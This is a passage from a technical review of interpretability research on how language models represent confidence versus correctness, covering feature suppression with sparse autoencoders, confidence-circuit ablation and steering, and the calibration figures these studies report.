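Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, came closer to the opposite experiment. They found the components that five models use to evaluate a text, for instance to rate its grammar from 1 to 5, and set the output of those components to zero. They measured factual recall on PopQA by having the models complete sentences such as "The capital of X is". To control for general damage, they also removed random sets with the same number of attention heads and MLP layers.

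| Model | Components removed | Recall before | Judging components removed | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 44.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 MLPs | 62.7% | 5.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 62.3% | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 60.3% | 49.7% | 62.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3 MLPs | 59.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that recall does not depend on the judging components in the Qwen and Llama models. The recall test is weak evidence for the two smaller models, because removing eight or more MLP layers destroyed recall whichever layers they chose. Their better evidence comes from a fact-checking test, in which Qwen2.5-7B judged 84% of claims correctly without its judging components but only 48% after random removals.

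In both Gemma models, removing the judging components lowered recall by 11 to 13 points, while removing random components did not lower it. The MLP layers seem to be responsible for the drop. When the researchers removed only the three attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, recall stayed at 60%, although accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge fell from 79% to 63%. Whether judgment and facts share components may depend on the model family. But these components evaluate text that the model receives, and they may differ from those that estimate whether its own answer is right.

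### Training judgment and watching accuracy

Fu and colleagues changed self-judgment directly by training seven models only to say whether they could answer a question. They then tested the models' accuracy and how well the judgments separated right answers from wrong ones. In another run, they trained the same models only on factual answers.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy change, judgment training | AUROC change, judgment training | Accuracy change, fact training | AUROC change, fact training |
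|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | −14 | +0.213 | +2 | −0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | +2 | +0.255 | +6 | −0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | +3 | +0.038 | +12 | −0.220 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | +2 | +0.088 | +7 | −0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | +1 | +0.030 | +6 | +0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 0 | +0.010 | +4 | −0.026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | +1 | +0.045 | +2 | −0.038 |

Improving self-judgment did not lower accuracy in any model with at least 1.5 billion parameters. Training on facts made self-judgment worse in six of the seven models, which would be surprising if self-judgment only reflected what the model could recall. In Qwen2.5-7B, training on facts mainly changed the early and middle layers, while training on self-judgment mainly changed the late ones.

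The smallest model's accuracy fell 14 points, but it may not have lost the facts. When it received fact training first and judgment training second, its accuracy ended 2 points above the original. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also matters. Llama 3.1 8B answered 73.5% of questions correctly after training in the same order, but only 8.6% when the researchers doubled the learning rate.

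Fu and colleagues could also greatly change a model's self-judgment without further training, and its accuracy barely changed. They took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had already trained to judge itself and placed a few words before each of 1,460 questions. Unrelated words lowered the average probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.18, while accuracy rose slightly, from 40.8% to 42.4%. Related but incorrect sentences raised the probability to 0.77 and lowered accuracy to 39.7%.

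## Suppressing uncertainty features inside the model

Removing whole layers can damage the model generally, which makes it hard to tell whether uncertainty and correctness share a circuit. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead split the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B into separate features. They looked for features that accompany uncertainty or wrong answers and switched them off one at a time or in small groups. They conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model, although some of their results suggest considerable overlap.

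### Sparse autoencoders

The numbers in the residual stream are hard to interpret one at a time, because a concept is usually spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites these numbers as a longer list in which most entries are zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, it turns each activation vector *x* of 4,096 numbers into a vector *z* of 32,768, then tries to rebuild the original from it:

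$$z = \sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The function σ sets most entries of *z* to zero. Training makes the rebuilt vector *x̂* as close as possible to *x* while keeping few entries of *z* nonzero. Each entry of *z* is called a feature, and *W*<sub>dec</sub> assigns it a fixed direction in the residual stream. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept.

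Patel and colleagues used two published sets of autoencoders, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, each with one autoencoder per layer. This gave them about 1.05 million features for Llama and 688,000 for Gemma.

### Sorting questions and features

The researchers used the 14,042 four-option questions in the MMLU test set, half to find features and half for validation. They took the most probable letter as the model's answer and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the four letters' probabilities. They labeled questions in the lowest quarter of entropy as confident and those in the highest quarter as uncertain, and left out the middle half.

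Patel and colleagues divided the remaining questions into four groups by the model's confidence and correctness. They compared uncertain right answers with confident right answers to find features that accompany uncertainty, and confident wrong answers with confident right answers to find features that accompany error. They kept a feature if it was significantly more active (*p* < 0.05) in the uncertain or wrong group.

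| Feature group | More active on | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | uncertain right answers | 700 | 7,766 |
| Incorrectness | confident wrong answers | 255 | 3,778 |
| Mixed ("confounded" in the paper) | both | 102 | 934 |

These labels describe when a feature is active, which may not be what it represents. An "uncertainty feature" could respond to hard questions or to a particular subject, as the paper acknowledges. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, showed that such comparisons can mislead. They selected features that were much more active on reasoning than on other text. Depending on the setup, 45–90% of these features also became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning.

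### Zeroing a feature at the final token

To suppress a set of features *S*, the researchers set their entries in *z* to zero, decode the result, and add the difference from the normal reconstruction to the residual stream. This amounts to subtracting each feature's contribution:

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*. Anything the autoencoder failed to capture stays in the stream.

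The suppression happens only at the final token, where the model produces its answer letter, so it doesn't change how the model processes the question and options or any facts it retrieves at those earlier tokens. It can only affect how the model gathers and uses that information at the final token.

Patel and colleagues tested up to five features per layer from each group, choosing those with the largest difference in activity. They first suppressed each feature alone on the discovery half and kept it if this lowered average entropy without lowering accuracy. They then suppressed all the kept features together and measured the effect on the validation half.

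### Effects on accuracy and entropy

Suppressing some uncertainty features lowered accuracy substantially. The largest drop was 10.21 percentage points in Llama, from a feature in layer 31, and 8.70 points in Gemma. Of the 160 features tested in Llama, 63 passed the screening, and suppressing all 63 lowered entropy by 0.38 with minimal change in accuracy. Patel and colleagues call uncertainty features essential because of the large drops, but this doesn't describe the whole group.

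Suppressing features tied only to wrong answers barely changed accuracy on average. In Llama, 68% of the 137 features tested had a near-zero effect, and the average change was −0.03 points. In Gemma, 42% of the 195 features had no effect, and the average change was −0.01 points.

The paper's main result came from suppressing the mixed features. In Llama, 55 of these features passed the screening, and suppressing them together raised accuracy from 61.91% to 63.01% and lowered entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. In Gemma, suppressing 39 raised accuracy from 67.65% to 67.85% and lowered entropy from 0.529 to 0.278. On about 7,000 validation questions, these gains amount to roughly 77 more correct answers for Llama and 14 for Gemma, and the Gemma gain could easily be due to chance.

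Screening by accuracy builds part of this result in. Suppose that suppressing a feature is as likely to help as to harm. Keeping only the helpful cases would still produce a gain, even if the group as a whole had no tendency either way. A comparison of screening rules in Llama shows how much depends on this choice:

| Rule for keeping a mixed feature | Features kept | Accuracy change (points) | Entropy change |
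|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls, accuracy does not | 55 | +1.10 | −0.619 |
| Accuracy does not fall | 59 | +1.18 | −0.618 |
| Entropy falls | 86 | −10.78 | −0.603 |

Selecting features by entropy alone adds 31 more, each of which lowers accuracy when suppressed by itself. Suppressing these along with the others changes an accuracy gain of about 1 point into a loss of almost 11. Of the 102 mixed features, 43 failed the accuracy test, so the paper's description of mixed features as detrimental applies only to a selected subset.

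Screening doesn't fully explain the gain, though. When the researchers screened random active features the same way and suppressed the same number per layer, Llama's accuracy (61.96%) and entropy (0.818) barely changed. The gain also appeared on held-out questions, so it isn't limited to the questions used to select the features.

The selected features worked on other tests too. Patel and colleagues applied them without a new selection to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and RACE, a reading comprehension exam:

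| Features selected on | Tested on | Llama: accuracy, entropy | Gemma: accuracy, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | ARC-Challenge | +0.81, −0.495 | +0.23, −0.102 |
| MMLU | RACE | +0.70, −0.455 | +0.63, −0.291 |
| RACE | MMLU | +0.75, −0.245 | +0.16, −0.040 |

All of these tests are multiple-choice, so they cannot show what would happen when a model has to produce a name or date itself.

### Higher accuracy, worse overconfidence

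Lower entropy is an improvement only if the model was too uncertain before. Patel and colleagues do not report calibration error, but their entropy figures alone show that Llama is badly overconfident when its uncertainty features are suppressed.

The calculation uses a known bound that Sason and Verdú (2017) list in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*. If someone always guesses the most probable option, the chance of error implied by the probabilities is at most half the entropy in bits. With entropy *H* in natural units (nats), the average probability of the top answer must satisfy:

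$$\bar{p}_{\text{top}} \ge 1 - \frac{H}{2\ln 2}$$

A tie between two answers meets the bound exactly, because the top probability is 0.5 and an entropy of ln 2 gives a bound of 0.5. For an entropy of 0.205, the top probability is at least 1 − 0.205/1.386, or about 0.85. Fano's inequality gives an upper limit, because for a given top probability, entropy is largest when the three remaining options are equally likely.

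| Model | Features suppressed | Accuracy | Entropy | Possible range of average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 61.91% | 0.824 | 41–76% |
| Llama | 55 mixed | 63.01% | 0.205 | 85–96% |
| Gemma | none | 67.65% | 0.529 | 62–87% |
| Gemma | 39 mixed | 67.85% | 0.278 | 80–94% |

With the mixed features suppressed, Llama's average confidence is at least 85%, while its accuracy is 63%. Expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so Llama's is at least 0.22. Before the intervention, Llama was overconfident by at most 14 points and may have been underconfident. Gemma ends up overconfident by at least 12 points, but its ranges before and after the intervention overlap too much to prove that it got worse. These figures assume that the paper measured entropy in nats. This is the cautious choice, because Llama's confidence would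 be at least 90% if the paper used bits.

The mixed features also help predict errors. A classifier that read just three of them, in Llama's layer 18, predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.805 for output entropy. When the researchers used this classifier to withhold doubtful answers, accuracy on the remaining 53% rose to 81%, but about 1,330 correct answers were also withheld. When the model could choose "I don't know" as a fifth option, it answered 91% of the questions, and accuracy rose only to 64%. Although suppressing the mixed features makes the model look sure of nearly everything, reading them can help a user decide which answers to trust.

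### Late features may choose the letter

The large drop in accuracy from suppressing a single uncertainty feature probably came from switched answers, in the sense used earlier, and need not mean that the model lost any facts. The feature is in layer 31, the last layer in Llama. By then the model has finished nearly all its recall, and little remains except converting the residual stream into logits.

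Multiple-choice questions make such switches more likely because the model has to match its answer to a letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B to find out when this matching happens. The probes could detect the winning option in the middle layers as soon as the model had processed the last option, but could detect its letter only in later layers, near the position of the answer. When the researchers reassigned the letters without moving the options, the early signal followed the option and the late signal followed the letter. Suppressing a late feature at the final token could therefore disrupt the matching without changing the chosen option. One way to check would be to ask for the text of the answer instead of a letter.

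Other research on the same kind of features is consistent with this. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 Gemma Scope features from each layer of Gemma 2 9B and found that those in the last third of the layers mainly promoted particular output tokens. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to a single word. In Gemma 2 2B, deletions in late layers changed that word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as deletions in early layers.

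To change the model's answers, a feature must push the logits of the answer letters by different amounts. Acting in a late layer is not enough, since entropy neurons act in the last layer and rarely alter the top token. The strongest uncertainty features may well push the letters' logits unevenly. Their average activity on uncertain and confident questions differed by more than six standard deviations, compared with less than 0.8 for the other two groups. Features that help set the letter probabilities should show a large difference, because the researchers calculated uncertainty from those probabilities.

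### Why the incorrectness features did nothing

Chance is one possible reason. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some will have passed by luck, and suppressing those features would have no effect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) corrected for multiple tests in GPT-2 and still found that 307 of 24,576 features correlated with correctness. The strongest correlation was 0.238, so each feature explained less than 6% of the variation in correctness.

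Other features may also compensate for the missing one. Cho and colleagues tested the same model and autoencoder combinations as Patel and colleagues. After they deleted a feature for a single word, the word stayed close to its previous rank in 97.7% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 62.1% for Gemma 2 9B. This is consistent with the larger share of incorrectness features that had no effect in Llama, although features for single words may behave differently. It also means a feature's apparent importance depends on both the model and the autoencoder.

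A third possibility is that information about correctness is spread across too many features for any one to matter. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) individually ablated 300 features selected partly for their correlation with correctness. On average, expected calibration error changed by about 0.01 percentage points. Steering with the top 128 features together lowered accuracy by 0.12 points and raised calibration error by 0.14 points. The activations still contain usable information about correctness. When the researchers used a probe that read the whole activation vector to correct Mistral 7B's answer probabilities on MMLU, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.2% and calibration error fell from 18.5 to 3.3 points.

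Patel and colleagues also kept only features that are more active when the model is uncertain or wrong, so they left out any that support right answers. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) looked for such components among ordinary neurons. Silencing 37 of them in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 62% to 43%. Silencing random neurons had no effect. Silencing the 37 also lowered accuracy from 70% to 62% on TriviaQA and from 61% to 54% on MMLU. However, the TruthfulQA questions had two options, so a model that had only lost the facts should have scored about 50%. The score of 43% suggests that the model was favouring wrong answers or failing to give a valid one.

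### How far confidence and answers overlap

The division into separate groups depends heavily on leaving out the questions with middling entropy. When Patel and colleagues instead split all the questions at the median, Llama's mixed group, whose features are associated with both uncertainty and error, grew 4.6-fold to about 470 features. The uncertainty group shrank to about 320 and the incorrectness group to about 90, as most of the former incorrectness features became mixed. The mixed group was now the largest in Llama, which supports the idea of shared machinery. In Gemma, uncertainty features remained the most numerous.

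The suppression results are evidence against the claim that changing a model's confidence must reduce its accuracy. Suppressing the 63 screened uncertainty features changed Llama's token confidence considerably but barely changed its total accuracy. Some individual answers may still have changed, because gains and losses cancel out in the total. But finding features that could be suppressed with little loss of accuracy required testing their effect on accuracy, and suppressing features selected by entropy alone seriously reduced it.

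All these interventions made the models more confident, but correcting an overconfident model requires making it less confident. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) tested both raising and lowering confidence in Qwen3-4B. They used short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in one of three boxes and the clues rule out one or two of them. The model should answer that the pencil "might be" in a given box if two boxes remain, and that it "is" in the box if only one remains. The researchers identified 20 uncertainty features, this time correcting for multiple tests. The features came from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate the computation of an MLP layer.

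Suppressing these features on stories where the model had correctly expressed doubt reduced uncertain replies from 99% to 0%, while suppressing random features had no effect. The replies became wrong only because doubt was part of the right answer, so the test provides little evidence about stored facts. In the stories, the researchers strengthened the features only where the model had been overconfident. This corrected 32 of 34 replies that said "is" instead of "might be" and turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know". They also activated the features on 140 questions about whether someone could do something, such as start a fire using kindling. Half of the actions were probable and half improbable. Some answers became less certain in both halves, so the intervention can add doubt where little is warranted. On the probable actions, however, the shift was limited, and very certain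 answers stayed very certain.

The same features barely affected numerical ratings. When Mazzaccara and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5, the model wrongly gave the top score in 241 uncertain stories. Tripling the features' strength lowered the score in only one of them.

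## Changing the stated confidence score after the answer is fixed

Mazzaccara and colleagues could change Qwen3-4B's wording by strengthening its uncertainty features, but its numerical confidence ratings hardly changed. The ratings may therefore depend on other parts of the network, which could be adjusted separately. It is safest to adjust them after the model has written its answer, because the answer can no longer change. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took this approach with two small open-weight models and cut the expected calibration error of one from 0.570 to 0.018 on factual questions.

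Changing the stated confidence score after the answer is fixed provides the strongest kind of evidence that a model's expressed confidence can change without making its answers less accurate. This evidence is weaker than the calibration figures make it look, partly because accuracy cannot fall once the answer is fixed and partly because the new scores seem to be nearly constant.

### Scoring a finished answer

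Zhao and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 on PopQA, MMLU and NQ-Open (a set of 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google). Each model first answered a question, then scored its own answer from 0 to 99 in response to a second prompt. The researchers intervened only during the scoring.

To find the components behind the score, they needed a single quantity that the network computes just before writing it. They used the gap between the logits of high and low scores, which they call the target set logit difference:

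$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{H}} \text{logit}(c_1) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} \text{logit}(c_1)$$

The high set 𝓗 contains 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, the low set 𝓛 contains 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and *c*<sub>1</sub> is the first token of the number *c*. Subtracting the low set's average logit from the high set's cancels any shift that all the logits share, so damage that lowers every logit by the same amount doesn't count as a loss of confidence. For Qwen on PopQA the difference was about 10, which makes a typical high score roughly 20,000 times as probable as a typical low one. When the researchers changed the answer in the prompt, the change in this difference correlated with the change in the written score at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

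### Swapping in the true answer

For each question the model had answered incorrectly, Zhao and colleagues made a second version of the scoring prompt that replaced the model's answer with the correct one. This raised the confidence score on some questions, barely changed it on others, and sharply lowered it on still others. They searched for the circuit using only the questions where the score fell sharply, because on those something in the network had been raising the score of a wrong answer.

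The fall does not mean that the network had recognized the truth. In Qwen, other replacements had almost the same effect:

| Answer put in place of the model's own | Change in logit difference | Top ten components also found with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another name for the right answer | −8.24 | 9 |
| A plausible wrong answer of the same type | −7.71 | 10 |
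| A distractor of the same length | −8.68 | 7 |

The circuit seems to respond to whether the model gave the answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer is true. When the researchers also ran the search on questions where the right answer had raised the score, they found a different circuit, made up largely of attention heads. None of its top ten components were among the original ten. Parts of the network that their interventions do not target may therefore be somewhat sensitive to the truth.

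### The confidence circuit

The search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the routes between them through the residual stream. The score of an edge from component *a* to component *b* is the change in *a*'s output between the two prompts, multiplied by how strongly *L* responds to *b*'s input:

$$\text{score}(a \to b) = \bigl(\text{out}_a^{\text{own}} - \text{out}_a^{\text{swapped}}\bigr) \cdot \overline{\frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{input}_b}}$$

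The bar marks an average over five steps between the two prompts. A gradient taken at one point can be close to zero for a component that matters a lot if that component is already fully active.

The 3,000 highest-scoring edges make up less than 0.6% of the total in either model. A network running on these edges alone kept at least about 70% of the effect, and adding more edges raised this to over 85%. Removing the 3,000 edges eliminated 74–79% of the logit difference. The circuit is also similar across tests, with at least eight of each model's top ten components on PopQA reappearing on MMLU and on NQ-Open. It depends somewhat more on the wording of the scoring question, as three rewordings kept between six and eight of Qwen's top ten components.

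In Qwen, nearly all the top components are MLP layers in the last third of the network. Llama's top component is an attention head in layer 14 of 28, and its list also includes several early MLP layers. Ablating some of these early layers one at a time had no effect on *L*, so they probably only pass the signal on. The components also overlap in what they do. The separate effects of Qwen's top ten components add up to 20.3, but ablating all ten together lowered *L* by only 8.5.

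Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on the same Qwen questions for the circuit that recalls the answer. Its list of ten components shares three with the confidence circuit's list (a Jaccard overlap of 0.18). Two random draws of ten from Qwen's 36 MLP layers, which dominate the confidence list, would also share about three, though random draws from all of its roughly 600 heads and MLP layers would share far fewer. The edge scores of the two circuits are almost uncorrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.004. The circuits are therefore largely distinct, though they probably share a few large components.

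### Ablation and steering

Both interventions act on the ten top components at the last token of the scoring prompt. Ablation replaces each component's output with its average over prompts containing a swapped answer, which is one the model did not give. Steering subtracts a fixed vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, from each component's output. That vector is the component's average output when the prompt contains the model's own wrong answer, minus its average output when the prompt contains the swapped one. In effect, both methods move the network towards the state it is in when scoring a swapped answer. The researchers computed the averages once, from a small set of questions, and used them for every question.

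The table gives expected calibration error first and the Brier score second, with steering at the strength that gave the lowest calibration error:

| Model and test | Before | Ablation | Steering (strength) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570, 0.495 | 0.018, 0.161 | 0.020, 0.161 (0.6) |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.507, 0.453 | 0.245, 0.273 | 0.088, 0.199 (0.6) |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171, 0.265 | 0.166, 0.269 | 0.074, 0.242 (0.8) |
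| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492, 0.430 | 0.295, 0.244 | 0.111, 0.130 (0.5) |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.551, 0.485 | 0.374, 0.304 | 0.103, 0.159 (0.6) |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281, 0.310 | 0.261, 0.298 | 0.188, 0.263 (0.6) |

Ablation was unreliable, removing 97% of Llama's calibration error on PopQA but only 3% on MMLU. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the error from 0.647 to 0.155 on PopQA but only from 0.626 to 0.615 on NQ-Open, where steering lowered it to 0.109. Steering improved calibration in every case, though less on MMLU, where the models had been less overconfident to begin with. Increasing the steering strength beyond 0.5 or 0.6 usually made calibration worse again.

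### Why accuracy cannot fall

These interventions could not have changed how many answers were right, because the answer is already in the scoring prompt when the intervention begins. Zhao and colleagues show that a few components control the stated confidence score, but they do not test how altering those components while the model is answering would affect recall.

Methods that convert one confidence score into another without changing the network also leave the answer, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. One such method is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores using questions with known answers. It did better than steering in all four comparisons, with calibration errors of 0.008 to 0.036 against 0.020 to 0.103 for steering. The comparison should have favoured steering, because its figures come from the best of several strengths on the same questions. Platt scaling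 is enough for anyone who only needs a calibrated score, and the circuit is more interesting as evidence of where the score comes from.

### Nearly the same low score every time

A calibration error of 0.018 could still come from a model that gives the same score every time, like the one in the earlier worked example that always says 60%. The Brier score helps to settle this. If *p* is the model's accuracy and its scores *c* are perfectly calibrated, then:

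$$\text{Brier} = p(1-p) - \text{Var}(c)$$

The last term is zero when the score is the same for every question. Scores that separate right answers from wrong ones vary from question to question, which lowers the Brier score.

Another of the paper's baselines, temperature scaling, gives an estimate of Llama's accuracy on PopQA. When applied to a single probability, temperature scaling can lower a high score towards 50% but never below it. It left a calibration error of 0.302. If it moved nearly all the scores to 50%, as it should for a model this overconfident, accuracy must be about 0.50 − 0.30, or 20%. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) measured a similar accuracy for the same model, 19.2% on a sample of 500 PopQA questions, and *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) measured 18.5% on the full set.

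A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.16. Ablation and steering at a strength of 0.6 both gave 0.161, so the stated confidence scores must have barely varied. Even if accuracy were 21%, their standard deviation would be only about 7 points. Ablation would tend to produce this result because it makes each of the ten components give the same output for every question, which removes whatever they contributed to distinguishing between questions.

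Llama did better on PopQA at a steering strength of 0.5. Its calibration error was higher, at 0.063, but its Brier score was 0.146, about 9% lower than the best score possible from giving every answer the same confidence. So its confidence scores still partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones under moderate steering, and choosing the strength by calibration error alone would have lost that ability.

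Results on the other tests are similar. On NQ-Open, the temperature-scaling baseline implies an accuracy of about 25% for Llama and 20% for Qwen. Giving every answer a confidence equal to that accuracy would score about 0.19 for Llama and 0.16 for Qwen, and the best steered scores were 0.199 and 0.159. On MMLU, the same constant method would score *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's accuracy, and this is at most 0.25. Qwen's best score of 0.263 is worse than that, and Llama's 0.242 is at most slightly better than a constant. The interventions removed most of the overconfidence on PopQA and NQ-Open, but they did little to help users decide which answers to trust.

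### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

To make the score informative, an intervention has to change it by a different amount for each question, which requires an estimate of whether the model will be right. Miao and Ungar found such an estimate in the model's activations and used it to set the stated score. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, mostly the versions without instruction tuning.

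Miao and Ungar trained one linear probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen, the first probe explained 55% of the variation on new questions and the second explained 85%. The cosine similarity between the probes' directions was less than 0.04, close to what two random directions in so large a space would give. To check for less obvious overlap between the two signals, they also extracted ten directions for each and measured the angles between the two sets. The average was 76–80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with about 79 degrees for random sets.

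The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions depends on the prompt. For this comparison, the researchers defined each direction differently, as the difference between average activations when confidence or accuracy was high and when it was low. When the model only rated its chance of solving a problem, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. When it rated its chance and solved the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. With this second prompt, activations that go with a higher stated score tend to go with fewer right answers.

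Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model's effort on hard problems raises its stated confidence. The name may mislead, because written reasoning can hardly be the cause. Their joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. Asking the model to solve the problem as well as rate its confidence seems to be enough to produce the effect. The +0.26 and −0.63 come from different layers, and neither is directly comparable with the 0.04 from the probes.

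### Reading one direction and steering the other

Adding the confidence direction to the activations moved the stated score over a wide range. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Mistral's average rating was 65% without steering, 23% with strong downward steering and 99% with strong upward steering. Qwen's score was harder to move, and its average on TruthfulQA ranged only from 53% to 64%. A direction found on MATH also worked on trivia and general knowledge questions. The exact averages are less certain than whether steering raised or lowered them, because Llama's unsteered average on TriviaQA is 48% in one of the paper's tables and 24% in another.

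Miao and Ungar combined the two directions in a two-stage method:

1. The accuracy probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt and predicts how likely the model is to solve the problem. The researchers calibrate this prediction on a separate set of problems, and it becomes the target.
2. They try steering strengths from −2 to +2 on those problems and record the average rating that each one produces. Reading this record backwards gives the strength for any target. For Llama on MATH, a strength of −0.5 produced an average of 29%, so a problem with a predicted accuracy of 29% would get a push of about that size.

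The model then rates each problem 50 times under steering, and the average becomes its stated confidence. It solves the problems in a separate pass without steering. The results on MATH, in percentage points of calibration error, were:

| Model | Unsteered rating | SteerConf | Two-stage steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

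SteerConf asks a model for confidence ratings under prompts ranging from cautious to confident, then combines them. Two-stage steering beat it in all three models. On a typical problem, the steered ratings differed from the model's actual success rate by 9 to 12 points, compared with 20 to 40 points before steering.

This method gives each problem its own target, which avoids the main weakness of a fixed push. But its ratings can be no better than the probe's prediction, which a developer could display directly. The model also rates its chance of solving a problem rather than the correctness of a particular answer it has given. The researchers tested the full method only on mathematics, so its accuracy on factual recall is unknown.

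*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* proposes training a model to state the probe's estimate, which would remove the need for the 50 extra ratings. The paper leaves open whether this training would improve or degrade the model's internal estimate. Steering avoids the risk of degrading it because steering doesn't change the model's weights.

### Confidence stored just after the answer

Changing a model's confidence without changing its answer would be difficult if the model computed both from the same activations. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether this is true of Gemma 3 27B, where the activations at the line break after the answer contain a confidence signal before anyone asks for a rating. They needed to show that these activations store confidence and not just a copy of the answer.

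Researchers moved activations at the line break from one question to another. When a question with a high confidence rating received activations from one with a low rating, its rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings caused much less disturbance, so the effect came from the donor question's confidence and not from inserting another question's activations.

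A follow-up experiment blocked attention between chosen positions to trace how information flows, using a short prompt that asks for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, and blocking attention from the rating position to the line break changed about 21%. But blocking direct attention from the rating position to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control. The model therefore doesn't seem to reassess its answer when asked for a rating.

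Steering had no effect on the rating at the position that produces the first word of the answer, and a probe there explained only about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 75% at the line break. The researchers found that Qwen2.5-7B also stores its confidence after the answer, and most of their tests gave the same result for the reasoning model Magistral Small.

This is a reason to expect that the score can change without the answer changing. A language model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so a change at the line break cannot affect the answer before it. Zhao and colleagues intervened even later, at the position where the model writes the score. If Llama and Qwen store confidence in the same way, the original assessment should remain intact at the line break even when the written score changes.

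### Commitment more than correctness

Whether changing the stored signal is harmless depends on what it represents. Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence rating predicts whether it will later show its answer or decline better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The average difference in AUROC was 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format.

This gap could arise even if the rating were just a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model declined whenever its rating fell below some threshold, the rating would predict declining almost perfectly, however poorly it predicted correctness. To rule this out, Kumaran removed from the ratings everything token confidence could account for. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The argument assumes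 that token confidence captures nearly all the evidence about correctness in the rating. That is plausible for these models, because adding the ratings to token confidence barely improved predictions of correctness. The assumption is less safe for reasoning models, since the probability of the final answer token reflects only a small part of their uncertainty.

The activations show a similar split. Just after Gemma 4 31B had answered, and before it had seen any mention of declining, a probe could predict whether it would later decline with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost exactly perpendicular. The answers formed two clusters along the direction that predicted declining. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later declined.

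Kumaran then took the direction for stated confidence, removed the part it shared with token confidence, and added the rest while Gemma 4 was choosing whether to show its answer. Pushing the model towards low confidence made it decline to show its answer more often. The effect was smaller when pushing towards high confidence, probably because the model rarely declined even without the push.

Lowering a model's confidence after it has answered can therefore still lead it to withhold correct answers if it also decides what users see. This steering acted directly on that decision, so it does not show that a lower written score alone would make the model decline. But a developer who leaves a confidence intervention running for the rest of the conversation should check coverage as well as accuracy.

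### Different quantities, not conflicting results

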